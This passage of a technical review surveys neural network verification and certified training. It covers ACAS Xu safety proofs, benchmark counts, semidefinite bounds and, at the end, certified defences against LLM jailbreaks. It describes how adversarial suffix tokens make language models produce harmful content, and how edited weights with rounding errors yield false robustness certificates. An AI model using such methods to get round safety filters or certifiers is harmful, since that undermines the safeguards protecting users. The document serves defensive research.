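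Neither reply disputes the mathematics, and the disagreement is mostly about how to present it. Cullen and colleagues support their fear of complacency with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, rather than with evidence from deployed certified models. They have good grounds for their narrower point that a robustness certificate rules out one kind of attack on one input but does not show that the model's answer was right.

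### False certificates from rounding errors

A certificate can also fail within the radius it certifies, because the proofs for Lipschitz networks assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round the result of almost every operation. The certified radius is usually well below the true one, and this margin might be enough to absorb the rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and co-authors, which has a computer-checked proof that its certificates are correct in exact arithmetic.

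Murray first searched close to the decision boundary for any false certificates. He found 30 for each of three image networks, but at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. He then searched at the usual radii, starting from ordinary test images and allowing only valid 8-bit images, and found no false certificates on normally trained networks.

The result changed when the attacker could edit the weights. Murray added a constant of one million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but standard 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so hidden values of 0.49 and 0.51 both become 0.5 after the cancellation. The output layer then adds up many of these rounding errors.

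| Network | Constant added | False certificates found | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss some cases. The edited networks lost less than two points of test accuracy, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the change. The practical risk therefore comes mainly from networks supplied by someone untrustworthy.

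A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant K of the exact network for the margin between two classes, and certifies an input only if

margin − K · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every other point of the ball. With a margin of 0.60, K · ε = 0.50, E₁ = 0.03 and E₂ = 0.04, the result is 0.03, so the input gets its certificate. Developers calculate both bounds by tracking the rounding error through the network layer by layer, after checking that no number becomes too large for the format. They can tighten the bounds before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

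The repaired check rejected every known false certificate. The table shows the share of test points that still got a certificate.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Repaired | Repaired, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network. A network of the same design trained on handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the handwritten characters.

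Methods that propagate bounds have the same problem. Murray compared his check with ERAN, a verifier that can account for rounding. When ERAN allowed for 32-bit rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images that it certified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the comparison undercounted some of ERAN's errors.

The repair certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules, which some accelerators don't. The program that runs the check has no computer-checked proof, although the theory behind it does.

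### Rules that hold but protect little

General safety properties aren't limited to a small ball around each input, but someone has to write them. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain why this is hard in aviation, where standards require engineers to break system requirements down into a correct and complete specification for each component. For a neural network, the intended behaviour is usually given as a set of examples, which doesn't define what the network should do on other inputs. A list of rules covers more than the examples but is still incomplete.

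Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids one advisory when an intruder is close ahead. It applies to about one part in 40 million of the input space, measured over the operating ranges of the five inputs. Such encounters may be more common than that in real flight, but a proof of property 3 leaves the network's behaviour unverified over nearly all of the input space.

Even inside the region, obeying the rule can't prevent an accident if the aircraft are at the same altitude, because they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by just over 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, and the region's geometry keeps the aircraft well inside that distance whatever the network advises. Property 3 is therefore best understood as a sanity check. A network that broke it would be suspect, but obeying it doesn't rule out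 bad advice during the previous minute.

A rule can also hold because its region is empty. Suppose an engineer mistypes the minimum heading in property 3 as 3.2 radians instead of 3.1. Headings only go up to about 3.14, so no real encounter satisfies the precondition. A verifier that restricts itself to valid inputs will then prove the rule at once for any network, even one with random weights. Engineers can catch most such mistakes quickly by finding at least one realistic input that satisfies the precondition and confirming that the verifier rejects a network built to break the rule.

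### ACAS Xu as a complete system

Property 3 concerns one advisory at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on every advisory during the encounter and on how the aircraft respond. Closed-loop verification analyses all of this together. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted it for the full set of 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the state before it reaches the networks, so that there are only finitely many inputs to try. Their method works backwards from a collision:

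1. Divide all near-collision states into small pieces, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each piece, calculate the states one second earlier that lead to it under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states where they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

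The rounded system is safe if no chain of states reaches the beginning of an encounter. If a chain does, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and without rounding.

The replay usually produced a real collision within a minute of starting the search. In one case, the own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way, even though it began turning as soon as the intruder came within range. A longer range might fix that. Another was more worrying because the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those are the same direction but very different numerical inputs to the network, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the collision.

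That jump violates none of the ten properties. Ruling it out would take a relational property, like those described at the start, that compares two runs and requires the same advice at both ends of the range.

Random simulation rarely finds such failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, and 0.07 per batch when the altitude difference was changing. They also point out that developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

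Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe against every intruder they considered if the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks without rounding, and it can't be extended to much lower speeds, because they found a real collision at 964 feet per second.

Clavière and colleagues had earlier analysed the original networks without rounding, at one pair of speeds (700 and 600 feet per second) and at equal altitude. They divided the possible encounters into almost 200,000 boxes and followed each forward in time, using bounds on both the networks and the aircraft. After 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The rest may be unsafe, or the bounds may be too loose to prove them safe. The proved share fell to about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. They suggest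 that the aircraft switch to a more reliable controller during flight whenever an encounter begins outside the proved states.

The two results are compatible because they cover different speeds and starting distances. Both depend on a model of the aircraft. If the intruder is faster and tries to collide, no controller can guarantee safety, so even a complete closed-loop proof needs an assumption about what the other pilot will do.

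### Why the accuracy costs differ

Training a network for certified robustness can lower its accuracy on images by tens of points, while building a safety rule into the VerticalCAS network changed accuracy by less than one point. A natural explanation is that robustness restricts a network's outputs around every example, but a safety rule restricts them only in a small region.

This explanation is incomplete, because robustness lowers accuracy only slightly on some datasets. Murray reports 98.4% accuracy on MNIST for a network with certificates for nearly every test image, about one point below ordinary networks. Handwritten digits of different classes are far enough apart that a classifier's output can stay nearly constant around each image without confusing the classes.

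Enforcing a rule on every input does not by itself reduce accuracy. The self-correcting layer enforced the CIFAR-100 category rule on all images without losing accuracy, because it could reorder the lower-ranked classes and leave the top one unchanged.

The Collision Detection benchmark gives a more direct test because both methods enforced the same rules over the same regions. The self-correcting layer still kept about three points more accuracy than ART, so the size of the region can't explain the difference. ART changes answers that the rules allow because it trains the network against a loose bound. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many correct answers the method changes, and a small region helps only because it usually contains few correct answers to change.

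### Safety rules on a mobile robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) found that enforcing a safety rule greatly reduced accuracy. Their robot follows a person from about one metre away. A network takes 541 distances from a laser scanner as input and chooses one of seven movements. The rule is that the robot must not drive forward if an object is within 20 centimetres in front of it.

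The ordinary network needed such a rule because an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object only 10 centimetres ahead. Lechner and colleagues trained three further networks with interval bounds, each on a stricter version of the rule, and tested all four on the physical robot in seven scenarios, such as driving around a table or along a narrow hallway.

| Training | Readings below 20 cm | All other readings | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
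|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighbouring | 0 to 3 metres | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One | 0 to 3 metres | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One | 0 to 4 metres | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The three rule-trained networks resisted the attack but drove much worse. Despite the paper's title, their certified training was for a general safety property, so the result contradicts any simple claim that safety rules reduce performance less than robustness does.

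Loose bounds probably caused much of the accuracy loss. The rule matters only when something is very close, but each box that the training has to cover lets almost all of the 541 readings vary over three or four metres, which makes the interval bounds extremely wide. Between levels 2 and 3, only the range of these readings changed, from three metres to four. They don't affect whether an object is too close, yet accuracy on the training data fell from 97.1% to 57.3%.

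An output layer could enforce the same rule by blocking the three forward movements whenever any forward reading is below 20 centimetres, and it would leave the ordinary network's choices unchanged otherwise. Lechner and colleagues didn't test this, so its effect on the robot's driving is unknown, but the option suggests that the loss of accuracy came from the training method rather than the rule.

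The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while the robot was driving forward, close to the border of the rule's region. Lechner and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They proved that such training leaves larger errors outside the region than inside it, but only by assuming that the ordinary training loss is at least as high as the limit enforced inside the region, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, although it covers only one robot and seven scenarios.

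A second network on the same robot recognised hand gestures that switch it on and off. Lechner and colleagues trained this network on attacked images, without proving it robust. Training against changes of one step in each 8-bit colour value lowered validation accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8% but had no visible effect on the robot, which misread only two gestures over the seven scenarios. Training against changes of two steps lowered accuracy to 71.9% and made the robot unreliable, with 18 gestures misread. The errors were spread across the scenarios.

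### Whether robustness and accuracy conflict in principle

Better training methods might remove these costs, unless robustness and accuracy are incompatible. Tsipras and co-authors argued in 2018 that they can be, using an artificial dataset simple enough to analyze by hand. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, each equal 0.03 times the class plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

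A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can shift the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sum's sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

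On this dataset, no classifier can have both 99.9% standard accuracy and 95% accuracy under attack. Inputs whose weak features point to +1 but whose strong feature is −1 make up 5% of the ordinary examples of class +1 and 95% of the attacked examples of class −1. A classifier that labels these inputs +1 gets 95% of the attacked examples of class −1 wrong, while one that labels them −1 gets 5% of the ordinary examples of class +1 wrong. More generally, a classifier with a standard error of δ can be right on at most 19δ of the attacked examples, so 99% standard accuracy allows at most 19% accuracy under attack.

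This doesn't contradict the proof by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that a robust classifier exists for any finite set of points if those in different classes are more than 2ε apart, because the proof doesn't cover new examples. In the artificial dataset, random noise in 10,000 features puts almost any two examples much further apart than that, so a classifier can be accurate and robust on all the training examples. Accuracy and robustness conflict only on new ones. For the same reason, measuring the distances between images in a dataset can't show whether the two conflict on new images.

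Human vision offers a better argument that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly. Lechner and colleagues note that people can't see a change of two steps in each colour value, so it can't change their answers. This doesn't show whether a network of practical size can learn to match people's accuracy and robustness at that radius from the available examples, or whether a verifier could prove the network robust.

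Existing results suggest that limited data and the need for a proof both reduce accuracy. Generated training images raised both the standard and the certified accuracy of the block reflector network, so the two can improve together. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, purely adversarial training gave about ten points more standard accuracy than the best provable network in the same comparison, and it also resisted attacks better. The ten-point gap therefore comes from making robustness provable with current methods rather than from robustness itself.

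## Why general safety properties have received less work

Mell and colleagues called the enforcement of general safety properties "largely unexplored" in 2019. Five years later, Shi and colleagues still wrote in the CT-BaB paper that certified training had mostly dealt with small neighbourhoods around individual examples, citing seven papers. They believed theirs was the first certified training method for Lyapunov stability. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues write that certified training can usually handle only a limited range of properties.

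People who propose a new method have a reason to say that little related work exists, so an independent count of that work is worth looking for.

### What the verification competition contains

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, accepts benchmarks from anyone. According to the competition's repository, most benchmarks in 2020 were image classifiers, and ACAS Xu was the exception.

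The mix of benchmarks is now more varied. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each with one network, one property and a time limit. All 25 benchmarks from the previous year returned, some updated. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes what 22 of those 25 check. The 2026 benchmarks are sorted below using these descriptions.

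| What the benchmark checks | Benchmarks | Share of instances | Share of total time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier or detector keeps its answer near an example | 10 | 60% | 37% |
| A rule that comes from the application | 5 | 15% | 19% |
| Application limits, but only near given points | 2 | 2% | 12% |
| A mixture of these | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 5% | 7% |
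| New in 2026, or not described in 2025 | 8 | 13% | 17% |

Robustness leads on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on what is counted. Half of the robustness instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, because each of its instances takes at most 20 seconds. Without safeNLP, robustness falls from 60% of all instances to 43%. A single team can also affect robustness's share. The α,β-CROWN verifier team proposed, alone or with others, seven of the 22 described benchmarks, including four of the ten on robustness.

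Sorting the benchmarks also involves some judgement. The power-grid benchmark, for example, considers only small changes to a known pattern of demand, which is the precondition of a robustness property, but it checks physical limits such as voltage, which is the postcondition of a safety rule.

More importantly, these are counts of verification problems, and the networks in a benchmark need not have had any special training, as the ACAS Xu networks did not. The counts do suggest that the people who build verifiers are not particularly averse to general properties. In 2025, a benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it. Four of the five benchmarks with application rules got in, compared with six of the ten on robustness. If general properties are neglected, they are neglected more in training than in verification.

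### The cost of writing a specification

The simplest explanation is that robustness properties follow automatically from a labelled dataset, while someone has to write general safety properties. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wrote the properties for that system.

Researchers have reused the ten ACAS Xu properties since 2017. The 2026 competition ran the same 186 instances as in 2023, and three other benchmarks also draw on ACAS Xu. One, Relusplitter, rewrites old verification problems to make them harder, and the other two are new variants called "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu. Four of the 30 benchmarks therefore go back to one set of prototype networks, probably because good specifications are scarce.

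For images, the specification engineers want may not exist. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation. Nobody has precisely defined that set for photographs, so engineers usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. On this view, robustness substitutes for a rule such as "recognise every pedestrian", which nobody can write as a formula over pixels.

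Even engineers who know the rule they want have had trouble stating it. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could refer to only one network and one run of it. It also could not name a vector of inputs, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needed a couple of thousand lines for an image with 792 inputs. Two benchmark teams worked around the language's limits by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, the allowed output of an aircraft taxiing controller depends on the input, so the team added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The power-grid team needed sines and cosines, so it built the calculation of each violation into the network.

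Version 2.0 removes many of these limits, including the restriction to one run. In 2026, four benchmarks existed only in the new version. None got enough votes for the main track, although Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most problems written in Version 2.0.

The benchmarks also provide a rough test of whether the meaning of a network's inputs determines which properties people study. The networks in all ten robustness benchmarks take images or sentences, while those in the five benchmarks with application rules take quantities such as speeds, positions or database keys. This fits that explanation, but image networks also have far more inputs than aircraft controllers, so the number of inputs might be the cause instead.

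The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, but both suggest that whether a network is checked against safety rules depends more on what its inputs mean than on how many it has. NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside databases and video streaming, checks rules even though some of its networks have up to 308 inputs. safeNLP has only 30 inputs but checks robustness instead. Those inputs are numbers from a language model's representation of a sentence, and nobody could write a safety rule about any one of them.

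However, an expert often has to write only the general form of a specification, not each instance. The Lyapunov condition, for example, is the same formula for a pendulum and a drone. When a database uses a network to predict where a record is stored, it already contains the right location for every key, so a program can generate the allowed error ranges. The scarcity of specifications is therefore a good explanation for the limited work on general safety properties in image recognition, but a poor one in control.

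### Bounds on small balls and on whole regions

Shi and colleagues emphasise a technical obstacle instead. They write that bounds computed directly on the whole region of a controller's states are "extremely loose". Robustness researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller ball.

The perturbation balls can be very small. MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues give as examples a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A safety rule for such a robot would have to cover movements of centimetres or more.

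Network size shows the same trade-off. According to the proposal for cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, its properties must hold over the entire state space, while most benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, cover only part of it. The cersyve networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and the Lyapunov benchmark based on CT-BaB uses a network of 275 parameters. By contrast, one robustness benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. However, some of its properties let only a single pixel change, and a problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that anyone can solve it.

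Loose bounds limit which general properties networks can be trained to satisfy, but they don't explain the slow progress on small systems. ART succeeded on the ACAS Xu networks in 2019, a year after interval training appeared, so the basic method for systems with a handful of inputs was available by then. CT-BaB applied a similar method to Lyapunov stability in 2024, and most of that five-year gap must have a cause other than loose bounds.

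### Monotonicity and individual fairness

Some properties reflect what the inputs mean but take almost no expert knowledge to specify. Monotonicity requires that an output never fall when a chosen input rises, so an engineer only has to name the inputs and the direction. NN4Sys includes monotonicity for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Collins Aerospace uses it for networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a given sensor reading.

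Although the property compares two runs, one can often prove it by bounding slopes. Take the two-unit network from the section on interval bounds, whose margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Within 0.15 of the point (0.5, 0.5), the first ReLU's input in this formula lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so its slope is always 1. The other ReLU's input lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so its slope is 0 or 1. The margin's slope is therefore 1 − 0 or 1 − 1 in x₁, and 1 + 0 or 1 + 1 in x₂. None of these is negative, so the margin is monotone in both inputs.

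This also proves robustness. If the margin never falls as the inputs rise, it is smallest at the corner where both are lowest, (0.35, 0.35), where it equals 0.2. Direct interval analysis gave a lower bound of −0.1, which was too low to prove robustness. A relational property can therefore be easier to prove than a property of a single run, even on the same box.

The proof fails on the full range from 0 to 1, where the slope in x₁ can be −1. The network violates monotonicity there, since at (0.3, 0.1) the margin falls as x₁ rises. Certified training could penalise a negative lower bound on the slope, just as interval training penalises a negative margin. In a related method from 2020, Liu and co-authors penalised slopes of the wrong sign at sampled inputs, checked the trained network with an exact solver, and increased the penalty if the proof failed. An older alternative is to forbid negative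 weights, which guarantees monotonicity but rules out networks like this one, where x₁ − x₂ needs a weight of −1.

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. In its simplest form, the decision must not change when only a protected attribute, such as sex, changes. The precondition is a box around one applicant that covers the attribute's whole range and keeps everything else fixed. Suppose a bank approves scores above 0.5, and interval bounds show that one applicant's score stays between 0.56 and 0.64 over this box. The applicant is then provably approved for every value of the attribute. As with robustness, the dataset supplies one such property per person.

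Cordeiro and colleagues point out that if a network encodes "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, the usual box of inputs also contains values such as 0.97, which don't correspond to any person but can still make the proof fail. Checking each combination of 0s and 1s separately avoids this, but ten yes-or-no attributes already have 1,024 combinations.

Ruoss and co-authors used certified training for fairness in 2020. They let the user define which people count as similar with a logical formula, and trained one network to map similar people to nearby vectors. They trained a second network to make decisions from these vectors and to be provably robust to changes as large as the distance the first network could leave between similar people's vectors. This turns a fairness problem into a robustness problem, so existing robustness methods apply.

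These properties fit poorly with the view that specifications are the main bottleneck. A monotonicity rule can be written in one line, yet the competition had no benchmark devoted to monotonicity until 2026, when monotonic ACAS Xu was added with 50 instances on 31 networks. VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of support for two-run properties may be part of the reason, but NN4Sys had included some earlier despite this. Both training methods, however, date from 2020, soon after interval training matured, which suggests that researchers take up a new property when existing tools fit it.

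### Attacks to beat and scores to raise

A dramatic failure also drew researchers to robustness. In 2013, Szegedy and co-authors showed that changes too small to see could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. Researchers could test new methods on standard public image datasets and compare them by a single number, certified accuracy.

ACAS Xu gave researchers less reason to work on enforcing safety properties than robustness benchmarks gave them to work on certified training. Most known safety violations in its networks caused little concern, and different groups' accuracy figures are hard to compare because the training data is not public.

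ART also soon proved the required properties of all 45 networks, so later methods could improve only the accuracy or the running time. Certified robustness training still has plenty of room for improvement, since the best ReLU networks are below 36% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Konstantin Kaulen entered a simple verifier in the 2026 competition partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish good tools from basic ones.

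This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Researchers can also change the situation it describes, because a general property doesn't have to be scored as pass or fail. CT-BaB's results, for example, include the size of the proven region and the time the proof takes, and both still have considerable room to improve on the harder drone problems.

### Work under other names

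Part of the imbalance may be only apparent, because some methods that enforce general properties are not usually called certified training. Two examples are optimisation layers inside networks and control barrier functions, which keep a physical system within a safe set. Mell and colleagues planned to borrow from both.

Cordeiro and colleagues call training guided by logical properties, often known as neuro-symbolic AI, "a booming area in its own right". They also name nine tools for verifying neural networks that control physical systems. These tools have a category in ARCH-COMP, a separate annual competition, so a count based on VNN-COMP alone misses much of the work on control.

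How much this narrows the gap depends on what one requires of the work. Logic-based training doesn't prove anything by itself, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe translating a formula into a loss as the weakest form of property-based training. In their diagram of the field, training and verification are parallel pipelines, and the link that would make both use the same property is still missing. They note that even for simple robustness, the property used in training has differed from the one verified. The claim that few people work on general properties is wrong, or at least badly out of date. The relabelling does much less to weaken the narrower claim that few methods train a network towards a proof over a whole region.

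### Correction at run time

Engineers may also have had less need to train networks to satisfy general safety properties. If a small output layer can block every forbidden advisory, they have little reason to spend days of training on lowering a bound. On the Collision Detection benchmark, the self-correcting layer guaranteed more properties than ART and kept more accuracy.

If this were a major cause, certified training should concentrate on properties that an output layer can't easily enforce. Recent work fits that prediction. CT-BaB and the method of Kong and colleagues both train a certificate function together with the controller. Without such a certificate, an output layer can't determine which actions keep the system safe in the long run. Checking monotonicity or fairness requires comparing two runs of the network, which an ordinary output layer also can't do.

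Run-time correction can help to explain why interest in ART's approach didn't grow after 2021, but it came too late to explain why there was so little to begin with. Mell and colleagues proposed their safe predictor in the same paper that described the area as unexplored, and the self-correcting layer came two years later.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations imply different outcomes when someone publishes a good set of specifications. If specifications are the bottleneck, new training methods should follow within a few years. ACAS Xu supports this to some extent, since its properties appeared in 2017, ART in 2019 and the self-correcting layer in 2021. But a training method can also come first and supply the specifications. The Lyapunov benchmark in VNN-COMP, for example, came from networks trained with CT-BaB.

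NN4Sys would be a better test because its rules are public and don't come from a training method. *NN4SysBench*, a larger suite from the same project, reports that current verifiers support such applications only to a limited extent. If training methods for its rules appear only after verifiers improve, that would suggest that technical limits have held back this work more than a lack of specifications. The new benchmarks for monotonic ACAS Xu and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, allow the same comparison from 2026 onwards.

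One could isolate the effect of loose bounds by keeping a rule fixed and increasing the number of inputs, for example by applying the same braking rule to a controller with five distance sensors and to one with 500. The effect of scoring is easier to test. The organisers of a benchmark that every method now passes could start reporting how much each network can be disturbed before a property fails, and see whether any researchers return to the benchmark.

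The best-supported explanation is that general safety properties have received less work for different main reasons in different fields. In image recognition, nobody can write down the rules a network should satisfy, and even if they could, bounds over large input regions would be useless. In control, the rules are available and the work has been growing, though mostly on small systems and often under another name. This explanation is provisional until someone counts the papers, ignoring their labels, by whether the finished network comes with a proof and which inputs the proof covers.

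## Whether either kind of guarantee can reach large models

Language models have both of the problems that have held back general safety properties. They are far larger than any aircraft controller, so it is hard to compute bounds through every layer. They also read and write text, so engineers can't define a dangerous situation by setting limits on five measurements, as they did for ACAS Xu. A guarantee would require both a precise definition of harm and a practical way to prove that a network this large avoids it.

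### The largest networks with a guarantee

DeepMind (2019) explained that methods for testing and verifying ordinary software are hard to adapt to neural networks because the networks lack structure and may contain hundreds of millions of parameters. Some guarantees now cover much larger networks. The table gives large examples of each approach.

| Approach | Parameters | Input | What the proof covers |
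|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 13,000 | 5 measurements | A written rule over a whole region |
| Semidefinite training | 20,000 | 40 numbers | A written rule over a whole region |
| Mixed losses with a complete verifier | Over 10 million | Small photographs | A small ball around each input |
| Lipschitz networks (LipNeXt) | 2 billion | ImageNet photographs | A small ball around each input |
| Randomized smoothing | 8 billion | Text prompts | Changes to a few words, with high probability |
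| Output layers | 24 million, with no limit in principle | Small photographs | A written rule about one output |

The largest network with a proof of robustness for small balls around individual inputs has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest network trained with the aim of proving a property over a whole region of inputs. Randomized smoothing and output layers that enforce a property avoid this size limit because neither requires analysing the inside of the network.

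### Semidefinite bounds over a whole region

Splitting a large region into small boxes becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) tried to avoid splitting by using a much tighter bound on the whole region.

Their bound starts from an exact description of a ReLU. If the input is y, the output z is the only number that satisfies

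z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0.

The last condition contains products of neuron values, which makes the exact problem hard. The method treats each product as a separate unknown, collects the products in a matrix, and requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of true products meets this requirement, so the largest output under these weaker conditions is an upper bound on the true maximum. A computer can find this bound in polynomial time.

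A simple network shows why the products help. Each of its 40 hidden neurons applies a ReLU to a different input, and the output is their sum divided by √40. Over all input vectors of Euclidean length at most 1, the true maximum is 1. Interval bounds allow every neuron to reach 1 at once, which gives 6.3, and a linear relaxation gives about 3.7. The semidefinite bound is exactly 1, because the condition z(z − y) = 0, summed over the neurons, implies that the vector of hidden values can't be longer than the input vector.

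Soletskyi and Dalrymple tested the method on an artificial task with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. They required the network never to assign a point inside or on the smaller sphere to the outer class. During training, they adjusted the weights together with the unknowns of a dual bound, much as in predictor-verifier training. They then recomputed the bound accurately for the finished network.

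| Inputs | Accuracy | Time to verify with the semidefinite bound | Time to verify with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 | 93.4% | 3 seconds | 106 seconds |
| 10 | 96.9% | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| 40 | 91.8% | 163 seconds | Timed out |

All of these networks provably obey the rule, and the largest took 20 minutes to train on a laptop chip. A network that always answers "inner" would also obey the rule, with 50% accuracy, so the largest network's 91.8% is a real achievement. But every error falls on the outer class, so that network gets about 16% of the outer points wrong. The method can't give the outer class a similar guarantee, because its bound on a sphere also covers everything inside the sphere.

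The result is much worse when the region is a box, where each input has its own limits. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the bound becomes too loose to guide training. They prove for random networks that their guarantee on the bound's size worsens with the number of inputs for boxes but not for balls. This limitation is serious because the regions in ACAS Xu are boxes with five inputs, which ART handled by splitting them. Computation is also an obstacle, because each step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. With a thousand times as many neurons, each step would take a billion times as long.

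### Certified defences against jailbreaks

Certificates for language models mostly concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. One kind of jailbreak adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe their method, erase-and-check, as the first defence against such prompts with a certificate. For an attacker who can add up to d tokens at the end, it works as follows:

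1. Ask a safety filter whether the prompt is harmful.
2. Erase the last token and ask again. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method catches the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. Certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which is easy to measure. That accuracy was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a smaller classifier trained for the task.

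Both figures hold for any d, but a larger d requires more computation and creates more chances to flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the smaller classifier. These acceptance rates are measured, not certified, but they matter because a filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%.

Defending against tokens added elsewhere takes many more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, defending against an attack at the end takes 21 checks, while defending against a single inserted block takes up to about 2,000. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, there are more than 10²⁰ versions to check, and limiting the attack to up to three scattered tokens still leaves about 167,000.

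### Smoothing over tokens

Randomized smoothing also works on text if the noise hides or replaces tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied it to harm detectors, which they made by giving language models a new system prompt. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability β. If an attacker has replaced d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^d, and the noisy copy then looks the same as one made from the original prompt. Suppose the detector flags a share p of the original's noisy copies. It must then flag at least

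p − (1 − β^d)

of the attacked prompt's copies.

With β = 0.1 and p = 1, this share is 10% for one replaced token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. The proof is therefore useful only if the system rejects a prompt when very few of its copies are flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. At that threshold, the formula can certify at most four tokens for β = 0.1.

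The tests used 50 harmful requests with a million noisy copies of each, and each certificate holds with 99% confidence. The last column in the table shows results for a version of the noise that replaces tokens with random ones.

| Detector | Average radius, hidden tokens | Average radius, replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

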